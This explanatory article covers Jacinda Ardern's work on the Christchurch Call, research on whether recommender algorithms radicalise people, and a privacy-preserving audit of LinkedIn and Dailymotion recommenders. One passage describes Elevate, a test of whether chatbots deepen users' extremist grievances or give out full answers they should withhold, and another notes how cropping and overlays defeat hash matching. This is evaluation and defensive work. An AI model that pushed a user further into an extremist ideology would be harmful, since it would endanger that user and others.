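# Jacinda Ardern on Algorithms, Online Extremism and AI Governance

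## What is the Christchurch Call, and what has Ardern's part in it been?

Jacinda Ardern, prime minister of New Zealand from 2017 to 2023, and Emmanuel Macron, the president of France, launched the Christchurch Call in Paris on 15 May 2019. It is a set of voluntary commitments by governments and technology companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online, such as attack footage and propaganda. The name also refers to the community that supports the commitments, which includes civil society groups. Ardern led the Call as prime minister, stayed on as its envoy after she left office, and is now its patron. She has drawn on it ever since to argue that outsiders should be able to study the algorithms that determine what people see, and that governments and companies should handle AI in a similar way.

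### The attack and the spread of the video

On 15 March 2019 a terrorist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. The attack injured another 50 people and the broadcast ran for 17 minutes, according to *The Christchurch Call Foundation*, a grant record from the Carnegie Corporation, an American philanthropy that later helped fund the Call.

Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours. *After Christchurch, we need more than digital-security theater* (Blue, 2019) points out that the company had blocked only 1.2 million of them at upload, so about 300,000 appeared on the site before Facebook took them down. These figures come from Facebook, cover only its platform, and count copies rather than viewers.

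So many copies got through partly because people worked to get them past the platforms. MFAT's *Case study*, the New Zealand foreign ministry's account of the response, describes an attack "explicitly designed to go viral" and concerted efforts to subvert the systems that platforms use against such material.

A video can also reach people who never went looking for it. A recommender algorithm is the software that ranks or selects the posts and videos each user sees, typically by predicting from past behaviour what that user will click on, watch or reply to. Researchers use the term algorithmic amplification when a recommender shows content to more people than a stated baseline would. For example, if a video would reach 1,000 people in a feed that lists posts in time order but reaches 3,000 in the ranked feed, the ranking has amplified it threefold against that baseline. Against a different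 baseline, the ranking might not have amplified it at all. Facebook's figures on the Christchurch video show how many copies the company caught, but not how many views came from its own ranking.

### What governments and companies promised

Ardern and Macron had a text ready two months after the attack. The G7 group of large economies, which France chaired that year, was already working on terrorist use of the internet, as were the European Commission and an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). The Call added to this work a single list of promises from both governments and companies.

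The Christchurch Call contains 25 commitments. Governments alone make five, agreeing to counter the causes of extremism through education, media literacy and fighting inequality, to enforce existing laws, to encourage news media not to amplify terrorist material, and to consider further steps, including regulation. Companies alone make seven, agreeing among other things to try to prevent uploads of such material, remove what gets through, let users appeal, address the particular risk of livestreaming and report publicly on what they take down. Governments and companies make the remaining thirteen jointly, and these include research, help for smaller platforms and a coordinated response when an attack happens. All the commitments are subject to human rights and "a free, open and secure internet".

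The Call's commitments are voluntary, and its text sets no penalty for supporters who ignore them. *The terrorist attack on Christchurch mosques and the Christchurch Call*, a Victoria University of Wellington working paper, also classes them as non-binding. The text does not define terrorist and violent extremist content, which governments define differently. The closest thing to a check is the Advisory Network, a civil society body that advises the Call and evaluates how its supporters keep their commitments.

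In one of the seven company commitments, companies promise to look at how their algorithms and other systems work, in case these lead people to terrorist and violent extremist content or spread it further. They also promise to look for "possible intervention points" and to make changes where they find a problem. These changes may include steering users away from the content or promoting credible alternatives. Governments and companies also promise to work together on ways of redirecting users, based on "trusted information sharing" about what the algorithms do.

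In this commitment, companies promise to examine themselves. Their review "may include" public reporting on algorithms, but this is optional, and trade secrets are protected. The commitment gives outside researchers no right to examine a recommender or the data behind it, so a company could keep it in full while the public learned very little. The Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, which Ardern announced in September 2022, was an attempt to build tools that would give outsiders this access.

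### Hashes and the crisis protocol

The Call's supporters had more tools for dealing with footage that someone had already identified. A hash is a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that software computes from a file. When one company finds a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash to a database that GIFCT runs for its members, without sharing the video itself. Another member can then check the hash of each new upload against the database. A match flags the upload, and that company decides under its own rules whether to block it.

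Hash matching can only find copies of material that has already been identified, so it is no help in the first minutes of a live broadcast. It can also miss altered copies. With the strictest kind of hash, changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different string. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, which are similar for images that look alike, but heavy cropping, overlays or filming a screen can defeat those too. In May 2022 a gunman killed ten people in Buffalo, New York, and the streaming service Twitch cut off the suspect's broadcast within two minutes. Kramer (2022), in *The terrorism database big platforms rely on*, compared the problem to a hydra, with new copies appearing elsewhere as soon as one platform removes its own.

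The system also depends on companies continuing to staff it. Paul Ash, who runs the Christchurch Call Foundation, said in The Spinoff's *What does Mark Zuckerberg’s big pivot mean for the Christchurch Call?* (2025) that the Christchurch video had appeared somewhat more often on X, formerly Twitter, after the company cut its moderation staff. He added that X had removed the copies when the Call contacted it.

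A crisis response protocol is an agreed plan for how governments and companies alert one another and share information after an attack with an online component, so that each platform does not have to find the footage itself. The Call's text anticipated one, and MFAT's *Significant progress under Christchurch Call announced at UN Leaders Week* records that Ardern unveiled it at the United Nations in September 2019. Countries, companies and civil society groups helped draft it, according to Scoop's *Shared Crisis Response Protocol*, an official release from that December. It operates alongside GIFCT's protocol for the industry and the European Union's own protocol. MFAT's *Christchurch Call*, a review of the first year, reports three working protocols, up from none on the day of the Christchurch attack.

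The Department of Internal Affairs' *How NZ responds to online crises* sets out New Zealand's own procedure. Officials decide what counts as a crisis by considering how much harm the content would do to New Zealanders and how widely it is spreading. The department's example of a crisis is the Christchurch attack, and its example of the level below is the 2019 attack in Halle, Germany. At that lower level, officials follow their normal procedures and keep watching, while most content gets only the normal procedures.

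All of these measures apply to material that people can identify and agree is terrorist. They don't address how recommender systems treat milder material, or how someone comes to want more extreme material.

### Who joined, and whether the United States is still in

Seventeen governments, the European Commission and eight companies backed the Call at its launch. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Eight companies, 17 govts support Christchurch Call* lists the companies as Amazon, Dailymotion, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, the French search engine Qwant, Twitter and YouTube, and notes that civil society groups were already unhappy with the process. Another 32 countries and international organisations joined at a meeting that September, bringing the total to 58. At that meeting, the companies announced they would turn GIFCT into an independent organisation with its own staff.

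After that the growth came mostly from companies. Zoom and Roblox joined, bringing the total to twelve, according to MFAT's *Zoom and Roblox join the Christchurch Call*. In November 2023 the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic joined, along with Discord and Vimeo (Witton, 2023). Macron criticised Google and Meta for staying away from that month's meeting. By May 2024 the Call had 56 governments, 19 companies, 13 partner organisations and more than 50 civil society groups. Ash gave much the same numbers in January 2025, when both Meta and X were still members. These are counts of endorsements of the text, and a company can stay on the list while doing little.

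The United States, home to most of the companies concerned, was the most notable country not to sign the Call in 2019. The Trump administration endorsed the Call's overall goals but said that complying might conflict with the free-speech protections in the US Constitution. DFRLab's *The Christchurch Call and the Failure of U.S. Leadership* (2019) contested that explanation. The same administration had joined a G7 pledge with virtually identical policies in 2017, and the only difference DFRLab could see was that the terrorists in 2017 were Islamic State militants, while those in 2019 were white nationalists. The similarity of the two texts does not prove this inference about motive, but it makes the constitutional objection harder to take at face value.

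The Biden administration reversed the decision on 7 May 2021. In *Statement by Press Secretary Jen Psaki*, Psaki (2021) called countering the use of the internet to radicalise and recruit "a significant priority for the United States".

Whether the United States still takes part in 2026 is uncertain. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from 66 international bodies. The White House's *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) does not list the Call, but it does list the Global Counterterrorism Forum, which the Call's own text credits with earlier work on the problem. This is only weak evidence that the United States remains a supporter, because the order followed a review of intergovernmental organisations and treaties, which might not have considered a voluntary pledge. Ash's count of 56 countries doesn't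 settle the question, since it dates from the week Trump returned to office. A government can also stop taking part without announcing it.

### From prime minister to patron

Ardern co-chaired the Call with Macron until she stepped down as prime minister in January 2023, saying she had "no more in the tank". That April she took an unpaid post as the prime minister's special envoy for the Call (The Irish Times, *Jacinda Ardern to help tackle online extremism in new role*, 2023). She held the post under her Labour successor, Chris Hipkins, and then under Christopher Luxon of the rival National Party.

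*Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron* announced on 14 May 2024 that a new charity, the Christchurch Call Foundation, would take over the Call's secretariat from New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet on 1 July. New Zealand taxpayer funding would end on 30 June. Ardern's term as envoy ended the same day, and she became patron, again without pay. The patron's job is to keep up contact with leaders, do outreach and raise the Call's profile. Ardern no longer represents a government, and Ash runs the organisation as chief executive. Leaders from government, industry and civil society formally decide its direction.

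Wolbers (2024), in *The Christchurch Call to Action Loses Its Government Funding*, welcomed the move, arguing that the government could have more effect on how companies moderate content by giving up its role. The Call then needed other funding. Luxon and Macron said that members of the Call's community and philanthropic donors had already made pledges, but did not name them. The New Zealand Charities Register's *The Christchurch Call Foundation* shows income of NZ$3,722,406 and spending of NZ$2,253,742 in the year to 31 March 2025, which is small compared with the companies the foundation deals with. The register's summary does not name the donors. One is the Carnegie Corporation, which made a twelve-month grant in December 2024 to support the launch and a two-year grant in March 2026 to expand the work, but did not publish either amount. The Call's community includes technology companies,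 so it would be useful to know whether any of them pay for the foundation, and how much.

The foundation still supports the original 25 commitments, including the crisis protocol. In 2025 it also became a partner of ROOST, a non-profit consortium that Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord set up to make free safety tools. The partnership is meant to develop such tools for terrorist content. The foundation has programmes on platform design and algorithms, on the links between violent misogyny and extremism, and on AI. The AI programme is growing while older forums struggle. In *Why Multistakeholder Action Matters More than Ever for Trust & Safety*, Ash (2026) complained that attention and resources had shifted towards AI and that fewer places remained where governments, companies and civil society could work together over time.

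The foundation's main AI project so far is Elevate, a test of how chatbots behave in conversations about violent extremism, developed with Digital Public Square. Mackenzie Rice, an adviser at the foundation, explained the design to Jankowicz (2026) in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*. Previous safety work had concentrated on whether a model would help someone plan an attack or make propaganda. Elevate looks at an earlier stage, when a person is still curious or aggrieved. Some scenarios have the user seek information, and test whether the model withholds a full answer when it should. In others the user airs a grievance, and the model has to avoid pushing them further into an ideology. The team tested 11 chatbots, and a chatbot failed a conversation when a majority of the judges said it had. The team did not require unanimity because people disagree about where the danger starts.

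## What does Ardern say algorithms and AI do to extremism, and does research support her?

Ardern makes three claims about harm, usually without separating them: recommenders spread extremist content, they move some people towards violence, and outsiders cannot tell how often this happens because the companies do not share the data. Experiments on YouTube show that recommendations can change what people watch, but the same experiments found little short-term effect on what people think and did not test whether recommendations lead to violence.

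### The attacker's account of YouTube

Much of Ardern's argument goes back to what the terrorist told the Royal Commission that New Zealand set up after the attack. According to the Commission's December 2020 report, he claimed that he seldom commented on extreme right-wing sites and that YouTube was "a far more significant source of information and inspiration" (reproduced in Informed Comment, 2020). He did visit the discussion boards 4chan and 8chan, but the Commission judged from the evidence it had seen that he made more substantial use of YouTube, which fitted his claim.

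Ardern singled out this passage when the report appeared and said she would take it up with YouTube. According to the Daily Dot, the company replied that it had tightened its hate speech policy in mid-2019 and that removals of hate videos had then risen fivefold. YouTube said it had also changed its recommendations to limit the spread of "borderline content", videos that come close to breaking its rules. If YouTube's account of its own system is right, the site has changed a good deal since the terrorist used it, and his experience is a poor guide to what its recommender does now.

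Ardern later gave a stronger version of his account. In mid-2022 she told an audience at Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, that "he believed himself to have been radicalised on YouTube". Lawfare likewise concluded that the site had "played a central role in motivating the shooter". The passage Ardern had singled out makes a weaker claim. It doesn't mention recommendations, so he may have found extremist videos on YouTube by searching, subscribing to channels or following links from 4chan, rather than through the site's recommender.

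The Commission had other evidence of how much he used YouTube, but the passage offers only his word for how the videos affected him, and he had planned the attack for publicity. The report may also be incomplete. In *Are Royal Commissions of Inquiry fit for purpose?*, Rogers (2026) writes that Chris Wilson and Michal Dziwulski's new book, *He Told Us*, exposes an "embarrassingly large gulf" between what they found and what the Commission disclosed. Rogers is concerned with the oversight of intelligence agencies, but a gulf that large is a reason for caution about the rest of the Commission's account too.

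### From the 2021 summit to Harvard

By the Call's second anniversary summit in May 2021, Ardern had made algorithms a priority. *Christchurch Call marks two years, hones in on 'online journeys' to radicalisation* (Cheng, 2021) reports her telling journalists that algorithms were not necessarily a problem in themselves, and that what mattered was whether companies were using them ethically. The Call's members agreed to look for ways to study "algorithmic outcomes", meaning where recommendations lead people, to find better points to intervene. Ardern wanted companies to be more open about this, and young users to learn how to handle extremist material that got past the filters.

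She did not spell out what ethical use would involve. She said companies wanted to use their algorithms for "positive interventions", but The Fiji Times noted that she did not elaborate on how they would change harmful ones. At the same press conference she said the Call asked companies "to do no more than uphold their terms of service". That request does little to address her worry about recommenders, because terms of service mostly govern what people may post. A company could enforce all of its terms and still recommend one borderline but permitted video after another.

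Ardern (2022) described the mechanism more fully in *Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern Commencement Address*, a speech to graduating students at Harvard on 26 May 2022. She said people naturally gather with others like themselves and look for confirmation of what they already believe. Algorithms then serve them what they seek, "sometimes before we even know we're looking". At best, she said, this personalises what people experience online, and at worst it can radicalise it. On this account, the recommender strengthens an inclination the user already has, which is a milder claim than saying it creates one. She declined to take sides on whether algorithms cause disinformation, and acknowledged that some Harvard scholars blame the structure of the news media.

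She also does not treat algorithms as the only cause of extremism. When someone at Chatham House asked how governments could prevent such attacks, she said the harder, long-term work was on social cohesion and on why some young people feel excluded or fearful enough to become radicalised. But she expected the "real gamechanger" to be the Call's work on content and algorithms.

### The "weapons of war" speech

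On 23 September 2022 Ardern addressed the UN General Assembly and widened the argument from terrorism to disinformation. According to Scoop's *PM Speech* (2022), she listed cyber-attacks and "prolific disinformation" alongside nuclear weapons as tools of modern conflict. She said a lie does not kill the way a bullet does, but hearing it repeatedly on many platforms might lead some people to take up arms or ignore atrocities. She wanted countries to put as much effort into dealing with these new weapons as they had with the old ones.

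Some critics took Ardern's words as a demand for censorship, as Jaeger did in *Authoritarian New Zealand prime minister demands that world leaders censor online speech*, published in the conservative Canadian outlet The Post Millennial. The argument behind the charge is better than the headline suggests. Governments control weapons by banning or restricting them, so a leader who calls false statements weapons seems to invite the same treatment for speech. Someone would then have to decide which statements are false, and Ardern's examples ranged from justifications for war to disbelief in climate change. A government could use her language to justify silencing its critics, even if the government was the one spreading lies.

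Ardern had anticipated part of this, saying leaders were "rightly concerned" that even light measures against disinformation could look hostile to free speech. She admitted she did not know the answer. She named only modest steps, which were to start with terrorist and violent extremist content, support research into how automated systems curate what people see, and find solutions through diplomacy that "do not undermine human rights, but enhance them". She did not ask governments to remove false statements. She also pointed out that countries had never seen international rules on older weapons as a threat to individual liberty.

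The speech therefore does not support the charge that Ardern demanded censorship. Concern about the scope of any rules is still reasonable, because she said that a free and open internet "does not mean the absence of transparency, expectations or even rules" but did not say what the rules would be or who would apply them. Her condition was that leaders "correctly identify what it is we are trying to prevent", which is difficult for terrorist content and much harder for disinformation.

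### The video on her own phone

Ardern herself came across the attack footage on a social media platform. GZERO Media's *Hearing the Christchurch Call* summarises a 2023 discussion in New York where she recalled reaching for her phone to post a message on the day of the attack and seeing the livestream. She had earlier given a more detailed account at Chatham House, saying that she opened a social media app a few hours after the attack, on her way to a plane to Wellington, and the video appeared and started playing by itself. The broadcast was over by then, so she must have seen a recording.

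Her story is good evidence that a platform showed the footage to someone who had not looked for it. It is less clear that a recommender chose it for her. If an account she followed had posted the video, a feed in simple time order could also have shown it to her, and the app's autoplay setting would have started it. The number of copies also leaves the role of recommenders unclear. For 24 hours people uploaded the footage to YouTube as often as once a second, according to GZERO Media's *Jacinda Ardern on the Christchurch Call*, but that figure, like Facebook's, counts copies rather than views.

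Ardern has more recently asked for more than openness. At the Sydney Opera House in March 2026, she argued that people should treat social media companies "as publishers, not posters" (McNamara, 2026, *Jacinda Ardern calls for stronger social media accountability in preventing online harm*). This would make the companies responsible for what they distribute, which goes well beyond the 2021 request that they follow their own terms of service.

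At the same event she credited the Call's crisis arrangements with preventing a repeat of Christchurch: "That's why you don't see that same kind of thing happening again." This claim is too strong, because the Buffalo gunman also broadcast his attack and copies of it spread. The arrangements have also sometimes been slow. Cheng reports that five hours passed between the first communication about the 2019 Halle attack and the formal declaration of a crisis.

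When she returned to the Opera House on 1 November 2026, she put more weight on politics and money. EconoTimes' *Ardern Urges Financial Security for Public Trust, The Guardian Reports*, which relays the newspaper's account, says she criticised politicians for worsening polarisation and traced much political frustration to the insecurity that globalisation had brought. She also described the Christchurch attack as a turning point in her understanding of how people could use online platforms to incite violence. This claim is about how extremists use platforms, so it would hold even if recommenders had no effect of their own.

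### What the experiments found

Researchers have tested parts of the popular theory that recommenders lead people step by step to more extreme material. In one test, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in February 2024, Manoel Ribeiro and colleagues compared what real YouTube users watched with what automated accounts watched after copying those users' histories and then just following the recommendations. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) quotes Ribeiro as saying that someone who followed the algorithm at random would "probably" see less radical content than they typically do.

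This result counts against the idea that YouTube's recommender usually pushes people towards extremes. But the study compared its recommendations with people's own choices, and some people already seek out radical videos. The recommender could show those people milder videos than they would have picked and still occasionally show an extremist video to someone who would never have searched for one. Brown calls the study a blow to the idea that algorithms drive "our political dysfunction", but the study measured what people watch, and dysfunction depends on what they then believe and do.

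*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on whether recommendations change people's beliefs. Nearly 9,000 participants used a video site that the researchers had built to resemble YouTube. The researchers altered real YouTube recommendations so that some participants saw a balanced choice of videos and others saw a slanted one. This let them create a filter bubble, where most recommendations favour one side, or a rabbit hole, where they become steadily more extreme. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania, and then answered questions about their views.

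The researchers altered more than 125,000 recommendations, which substantially affected what people chose to watch but had only limited effects on their opinions about policy. Because the researchers assigned the recommendations at random, they could separate the recommender's effect from people's existing tastes, which studies of ordinary viewing struggle to do. This is the best evidence here against the simple view that recommendations change what people believe by changing what they watch.

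The experiment does not settle Ardern's claim about violence. Participants watched for less than half an hour, while someone who becomes an extremist may watch for years. The experiment also measured opinions on policy, which are very different from a willingness to kill. And an experiment of this size would miss a rare but serious effect. If recommendations moved one user in 100,000 towards violence, that would be 10,000 people on a platform with a billion users. Among 9,000 participants, the expected number is 0.09, so the experiment would most likely include no one affected in this way.

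A personal account such as the terrorist's covers years and concerns someone who did turn to violence, so it can suggest mechanisms that a short experiment would miss. But it cannot show what he would have done without YouTube. Millions of people have watched the same kinds of video and harmed nobody, and he may have sought out the videos because his views were already extreme. Collecting many such accounts would not solve this problem unless researchers compared their subjects with people who saw similar material and did not become violent.

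Recommenders may also affect how people feel about opponents more than what they think about policy. In a later experiment during the 2024 US election, changing the ranking of posts on X did affect polarisation. A researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain suggested that this helps reconcile the mixed results, because changing how much hostility people see has a measurable effect, while changing which side's views they see often does little. The same researcher warned that the study measured short-term effects on people whose feeds were already full of politics. The result still fits Ardern's worry about division better than the YouTube results do, although disliking the other party is very far from terrorism.

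### Chatbots and other AI

Ardern has been more tentative about AI. In the 2023 discussion she said it might improve content moderation, but might also add to the disinformation that contributes to radicalisation. She repeated the point in an interview at the Paris Peace Forum (GZERO Media, 2025), saying AI could provide "interventions and disruption" or "increase radicalization". Both could happen at once, with different systems or different people, so it's hard to see what finding would prove her wrong. It would be more useful to know which effect is larger, and for whom.

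It is easiest to be optimistic about AI in content moderation. Unlike hash matching, an AI model that recognises violent scenes could flag a new video while it is still live. Ardern said that smaller operators need such tools, which makes sense because they cannot afford the moderation teams that large platforms have. But such a model may also mistake a news report or a human rights group's evidence for propaganda.

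Chatbots might do harm in a different way from recommenders, which select from what other people have made. A chatbot writes its replies for one person, and can keep agreeing with a grievance or answering doubts for as long as that person goes on typing. The small effects in the YouTube experiments are therefore weak evidence that chatbots are safe.

In the 2025 interview Ardern pointed to Elevate, the Christchurch Call Foundation's chatbot tests. Developers can use the results to fix bad replies, but the tests cannot show whether those replies would make a real person more extreme. To find that out, researchers would need to assign real people to different conversations and follow their views afterwards. They would face the same problem as Liu and colleagues, because hardly any of their participants would be at risk of violence.

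### What outsiders cannot see

Ardern's claim about missing data is partly right. Outsiders have learned a fair amount without the companies' internal records, by sending automated accounts through YouTube or building a copy of it. But these methods cannot show what a platform recommended over several years to the few people who became violent, what those people picked, or what similar users who never hurt anyone saw. The platforms are the most likely to hold those records.

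If outsiders cannot tell whether recommendation algorithms push people towards violence, neither can Ardern. This uncertainty doesn't weaken her argument for opening up the data, and arguably strengthens it, because nobody can rule the harm out. But her more confident statements about YouTube and the Christchurch terrorist are less well supported.

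## What did the 2022 algorithm project do, and what did it find?

The Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes paid for software that let four researchers analyse recommendation records at LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion without seeing the records themselves. They measured how unevenly the two sites distributed recommendations, and found that Dailymotion did not give extra promotion to highly suggestive videos. Judging by the published summaries, they did not examine terrorist or violent extremist content, even though concern about such content was the reason for the project.

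### Why the Call wanted outside researchers

In 2019, companies promised to review their algorithms, and in 2021 the Christchurch Call's members agreed to look for safe ways to study them. Little had come of either promise by September 2022, when Ardern asked her Cabinet for money. In her paper, released in DPMC's *Christchurch Call Research Partnership* (2022), she blamed a "dearth of independent research" for holding the Call back. She wanted a tool that would help researchers overcome the legal and commercial obstacles to getting data.

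Researchers with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body, already had a study in mind to test whether recommenders change how users respond to extremist content. Their late 2022 report, later published as the OECD's *Transparency mechanisms for social media recommender algorithms* (2025), proposes that a company compare users whose feeds came from different versions of its recommender, or compare a ranked feed with a chronological one. The company would then measure how often each group engaged with extremist or borderline material. Outside researchers would work with the company's engineers, and everyone would register the hypothesis in advance so that the company could not pick the results it liked.

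A GIFCT working group discussed this design in 2022 and raised two main difficulties. Users might have to give extra consent, and platforms remove terrorist content so quickly that little is left to study. GPAI's answer to the second was to use old logs, which may record how people responded to a video before the company identified it as terrorist content. The working group included no company engineers, so it heard their technical objections only second-hand.

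Twitter informally offered to run the GPAI study, but wanted to connect it to work it had begun in January 2022 with OpenMined. This non-profit develops privacy-enhancing technologies, which are methods for getting answers from data without revealing the data itself. Talks about combining the two did not continue. The GPAI researchers were willing to use OpenMined's tools, but warned against waiting for them, because Twitter had already published a similar study without such tools.

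### The money and the missing platforms

A Cabinet committee approved NZ$917,000 on 14 September 2022, and Ardern announced the Initiative in New York the following week. The partners expected the first project to cost about US$1.5 million and take about nine months, according to the announcement reprinted in AmCham New Zealand's *Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes* (2022). The project had three milestones: OpenMined would build the software, test it on synthetic data, and then have trusted partners use it on real data to show that they could reproduce a known result.

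Microsoft pledged US$500,000 in *Expanding our commitments to countering violent extremism online* (2022), and New Zealand's share was worth roughly US$550,000 at the time. It is unclear who was to pay the remaining US$450,000 or so. The Cabinet paper describes the project as "jointly funded" with the US government, Twitter and Microsoft, but the announcement mentions funding only from New Zealand and Microsoft, crediting the United States with "support" and Twitter with providing the proof of concept.

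In *The big three missing from Christchurch Call announcement*, Rawhiti-Connell pointed out that Meta, Google and TikTok had combined annual revenue of $400 billion but had not joined the US$1.5 million project. RNZ (2022) asked whether the project could undercut extremism on social media without input from the biggest companies. Their absence was a serious gap because the Christchurch terrorist had broadcast on Meta's Facebook and named Google's YouTube as his main source of inspiration. Software tested on smaller sites might later work on these platforms, but findings about one company's recommender tell researchers little about another's.

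### Twitter drops out

The partners planned to reproduce a known result, Twitter's own study of political amplification. Twitter had compared its ranked timeline with a chronological one and found that ranking amplified politicians' tweets in general. In six of the seven countries it examined, right-wing politicians gained more than left-wing ones, according to the Guardian report quoted in Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*. Repeating the study would have been a good test of the software because the result the outsiders should get was already known. The study also had a control group without the ranked feed, and most records of what people see online have no such group.

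Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, about five weeks after the announcement. The Spinoff's *‘Unknown territory’* noted that one of the first people he fired was Vijaya Gadde, the executive who had welcomed the Initiative on Twitter's behalf. He also fired members of the machine learning ethics team that was to provide the proof of concept. According to Victoria University of Wellington's *What does Elon Musk’s Twitter takeover mean for the Christchurch Call?* (2022), the entire team New Zealand had planned to work with was gone.

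The replication apparently never happened. *OpenMined*, a case study OpenMined wrote for a UK government catalogue, lists only LinkedIn and Dailymotion as places where OpenMined installed the software. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) also mentions a collaboration with Twitter but gives no results. Both participating platforms already had ties to the Call, LinkedIn through its owner, Microsoft, and Dailymotion as a supporter since the Call's launch. The first phase ended on 11 November 2023, almost fourteen months after the announcement.

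### How a study worked

Beers and Toner describe the Dailymotion study from start to finish:

1. Dailymotion loaded its data onto a secure server with PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software. The data connected each video's title and tags with how strongly the algorithm recommended it.
2. Dailymotion gave the researchers mock data, so that they could develop their code without touching the real records.
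3. The researchers proposed a question, which was whether the algorithms amplified more suggestive videos. They sent their code and explained exactly what it would do.
4. Dailymotion's staff reviewed the proposal and approved it.
5. The code ran on the real data, and only the result went back to the researchers.

This is called remote execution because researchers send their code to the data instead of receiving the data themselves. Outsiders have usually had to obtain a copy of a system, travel to a secure site, or use whatever interface the company chose to build. These routes often involve long legal negotiations. Beers and Toner report that, at Dailymotion, the researchers never saw the underlying data, so neither side needed an extensive legal review.

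### Why rare content is the hardest to study

Keeping the records on a company's server does not fully protect its users, because the answers to researchers' queries can reveal something about a person. For example, a researcher could ask how many members of a group saw a post, then ask again with one member left out. If the count falls by one, that member saw the post.

LinkedIn guarded against this by requiring differential privacy, which adds measured random noise to each answer. According to OpenDP, the project whose software added the noise, LinkedIn's data managers set the limits on privacy loss, called privacy budgets.

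The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one person's records. A method M of answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller value of the privacy parameter ε (epsilon) protects people more. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including one person's records can make any given answer at most about 10.5% more likely. Anyone who sees the answer therefore learns very little about that person.

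The usual method for a count is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and peaks sharply at zero. If each user can add at most one to the count, the noise needs a scale of 1/ε, which gives a standard deviation of √2/ε. In an illustrative example that doesn't use LinkedIn's figures, ε = 0.1 gives a standard deviation of about 14, which is negligible for a count of 10,000 but about 70% of a count of 20.

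Comparing two groups is even harder. Suppose two groups of the same size have feeds that use different rankings, and 20 people in the first group see an extremist video while 40 in the second do. The second ranking has doubled exposure, but the noise in the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of 20, as large as the difference itself, so a researcher could not reliably tell this doubling from no change.

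A platform can allow a larger ε. At ε = 1, the standard deviation falls to about 1.4, and a count of 20 becomes usable. But privacy losses add up, so this one question uses as much of the privacy budget as ten questions at ε = 0.1. Someone studying rare material may therefore be able to ask far fewer questions. If one person can account for 30 rows of data, fully protecting that person takes 30 times as much noise, unless the researcher limits how many rows each user can contribute.

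Terrorist content, the Call's central subject, is the hardest material to study this way because it is usually rare on large platforms, which remove it. Borderline material would be easier to study because there is more of it.

A limited budget also makes good mock data valuable, because researchers can correct their mistakes on it without affecting anyone's privacy. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study would have been impossible without LinkedIn's mock data, but that the mock data was smaller and tidier than the real data, which had long tails and many outliers. The researchers had to discover this through repeated requests to the real system.

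Accounts differ on whether Dailymotion used differential privacy. OpenMined's case study says it was required for every result. Wagh and colleagues write that Dailymotion chose to have staff approve each query by hand instead, but they also call one of its calculations differentially private. The case study mentions both manual and automated ways of adding the noise that differential privacy relies on, which may explain some of the confusion.

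### What the researchers found

Jiahao Chen, Jack Bandy, Dave Buckley and Ruchi Bhatia published the full technical report in 2024. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* summarises it, and Wagh and colleagues give more of the figures.

LinkedIn supplied about 70 million rows, each recording the top-ranked post in a user's feed during one session. The researchers looked at how activity differed across 18 industries and how the choice of algorithm affected the job advertisements people saw. Technology, finance and law were two to three times as prominent on LinkedIn as in US employment, while manual work was under-represented.

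The comparison does not support Wagh and colleagues' claim that their system can uncover subtle algorithmic bias. LinkedIn is a professional network, so it probably has more members and posts from office-based industries, and a chronological feed could show the same imbalance. To isolate the algorithm's effect, the researchers would have needed to compare the top-ranked posts with all the posts LinkedIn could have shown.

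The researchers also used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the recommendations were. The coefficient is 0 when every item gets the same number of recommendations and approaches 1 when a single item gets nearly all of them.

| Algorithm | Gini coefficient | Share going to the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, AI ranker | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 25% |
| LinkedIn, traditional ranker | 0.28 ± 0.02 | 23% |
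| Dailymotion, algorithm A | 0.68 ± 0.03 | 75% |
| Dailymotion, algorithm B | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 48% |

OpenMined emphasised the contrast between Dailymotion and LinkedIn. Dailymotion's main algorithm gave 75% of recommendations to the top 10% of videos. But the LinkedIn data cover only the first post in each session, and people use a video site differently from a professional network, so the contrast may have little to do with how the algorithms work. Comparing LinkedIn's AI ranker with its traditional one is more informative. The AI ranker's results were barely more concentrated, and the margins of error overlap.

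The work on suggestive videos came closest to the Call's concerns. Dailymotion supplied 10 million recommendation records and an internal score for each video that combined signs of violence and sexual content. Algorithm A, which handled 77% of traffic, recommended videos across the whole range of scores. Algorithms B and C recommended only videos that scored below 0.5. Wagh and colleagues suspect that Dailymotion separated them deliberately to satisfy advertisers or regulators. The main conclusion, according to Beers and Toner, was that the algorithms did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

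This is mildly reassuring about Dailymotion, but it isn't a finding about extremism. The score doesn't distinguish a terrorist's video from a violent or sexual film, and a calm lecture promoting an extremist ideology could score close to zero. Beers and Toner also don't say what baseline "disproportionately" is measured against.

### What the platforms still controlled

The companies could refuse any question. Beers and Toner note that this has been true of every deployment of OpenMined's software so far, and suggest that legislation may be needed to make companies accept important research. Their example is a US bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to give data to projects vetted by the National Science Foundation. Without such a law, a company worried about extremist content on its site can approve a study of job advertisements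 and refuse a more important study of that content.

Researchers also had to trust the company not to delete logs or substitute a different model for the audited one. The software protected the company's data from researchers much better than it protected researchers from being misled. Beers and Toner list safeguards against this tampering as something future versions could add.

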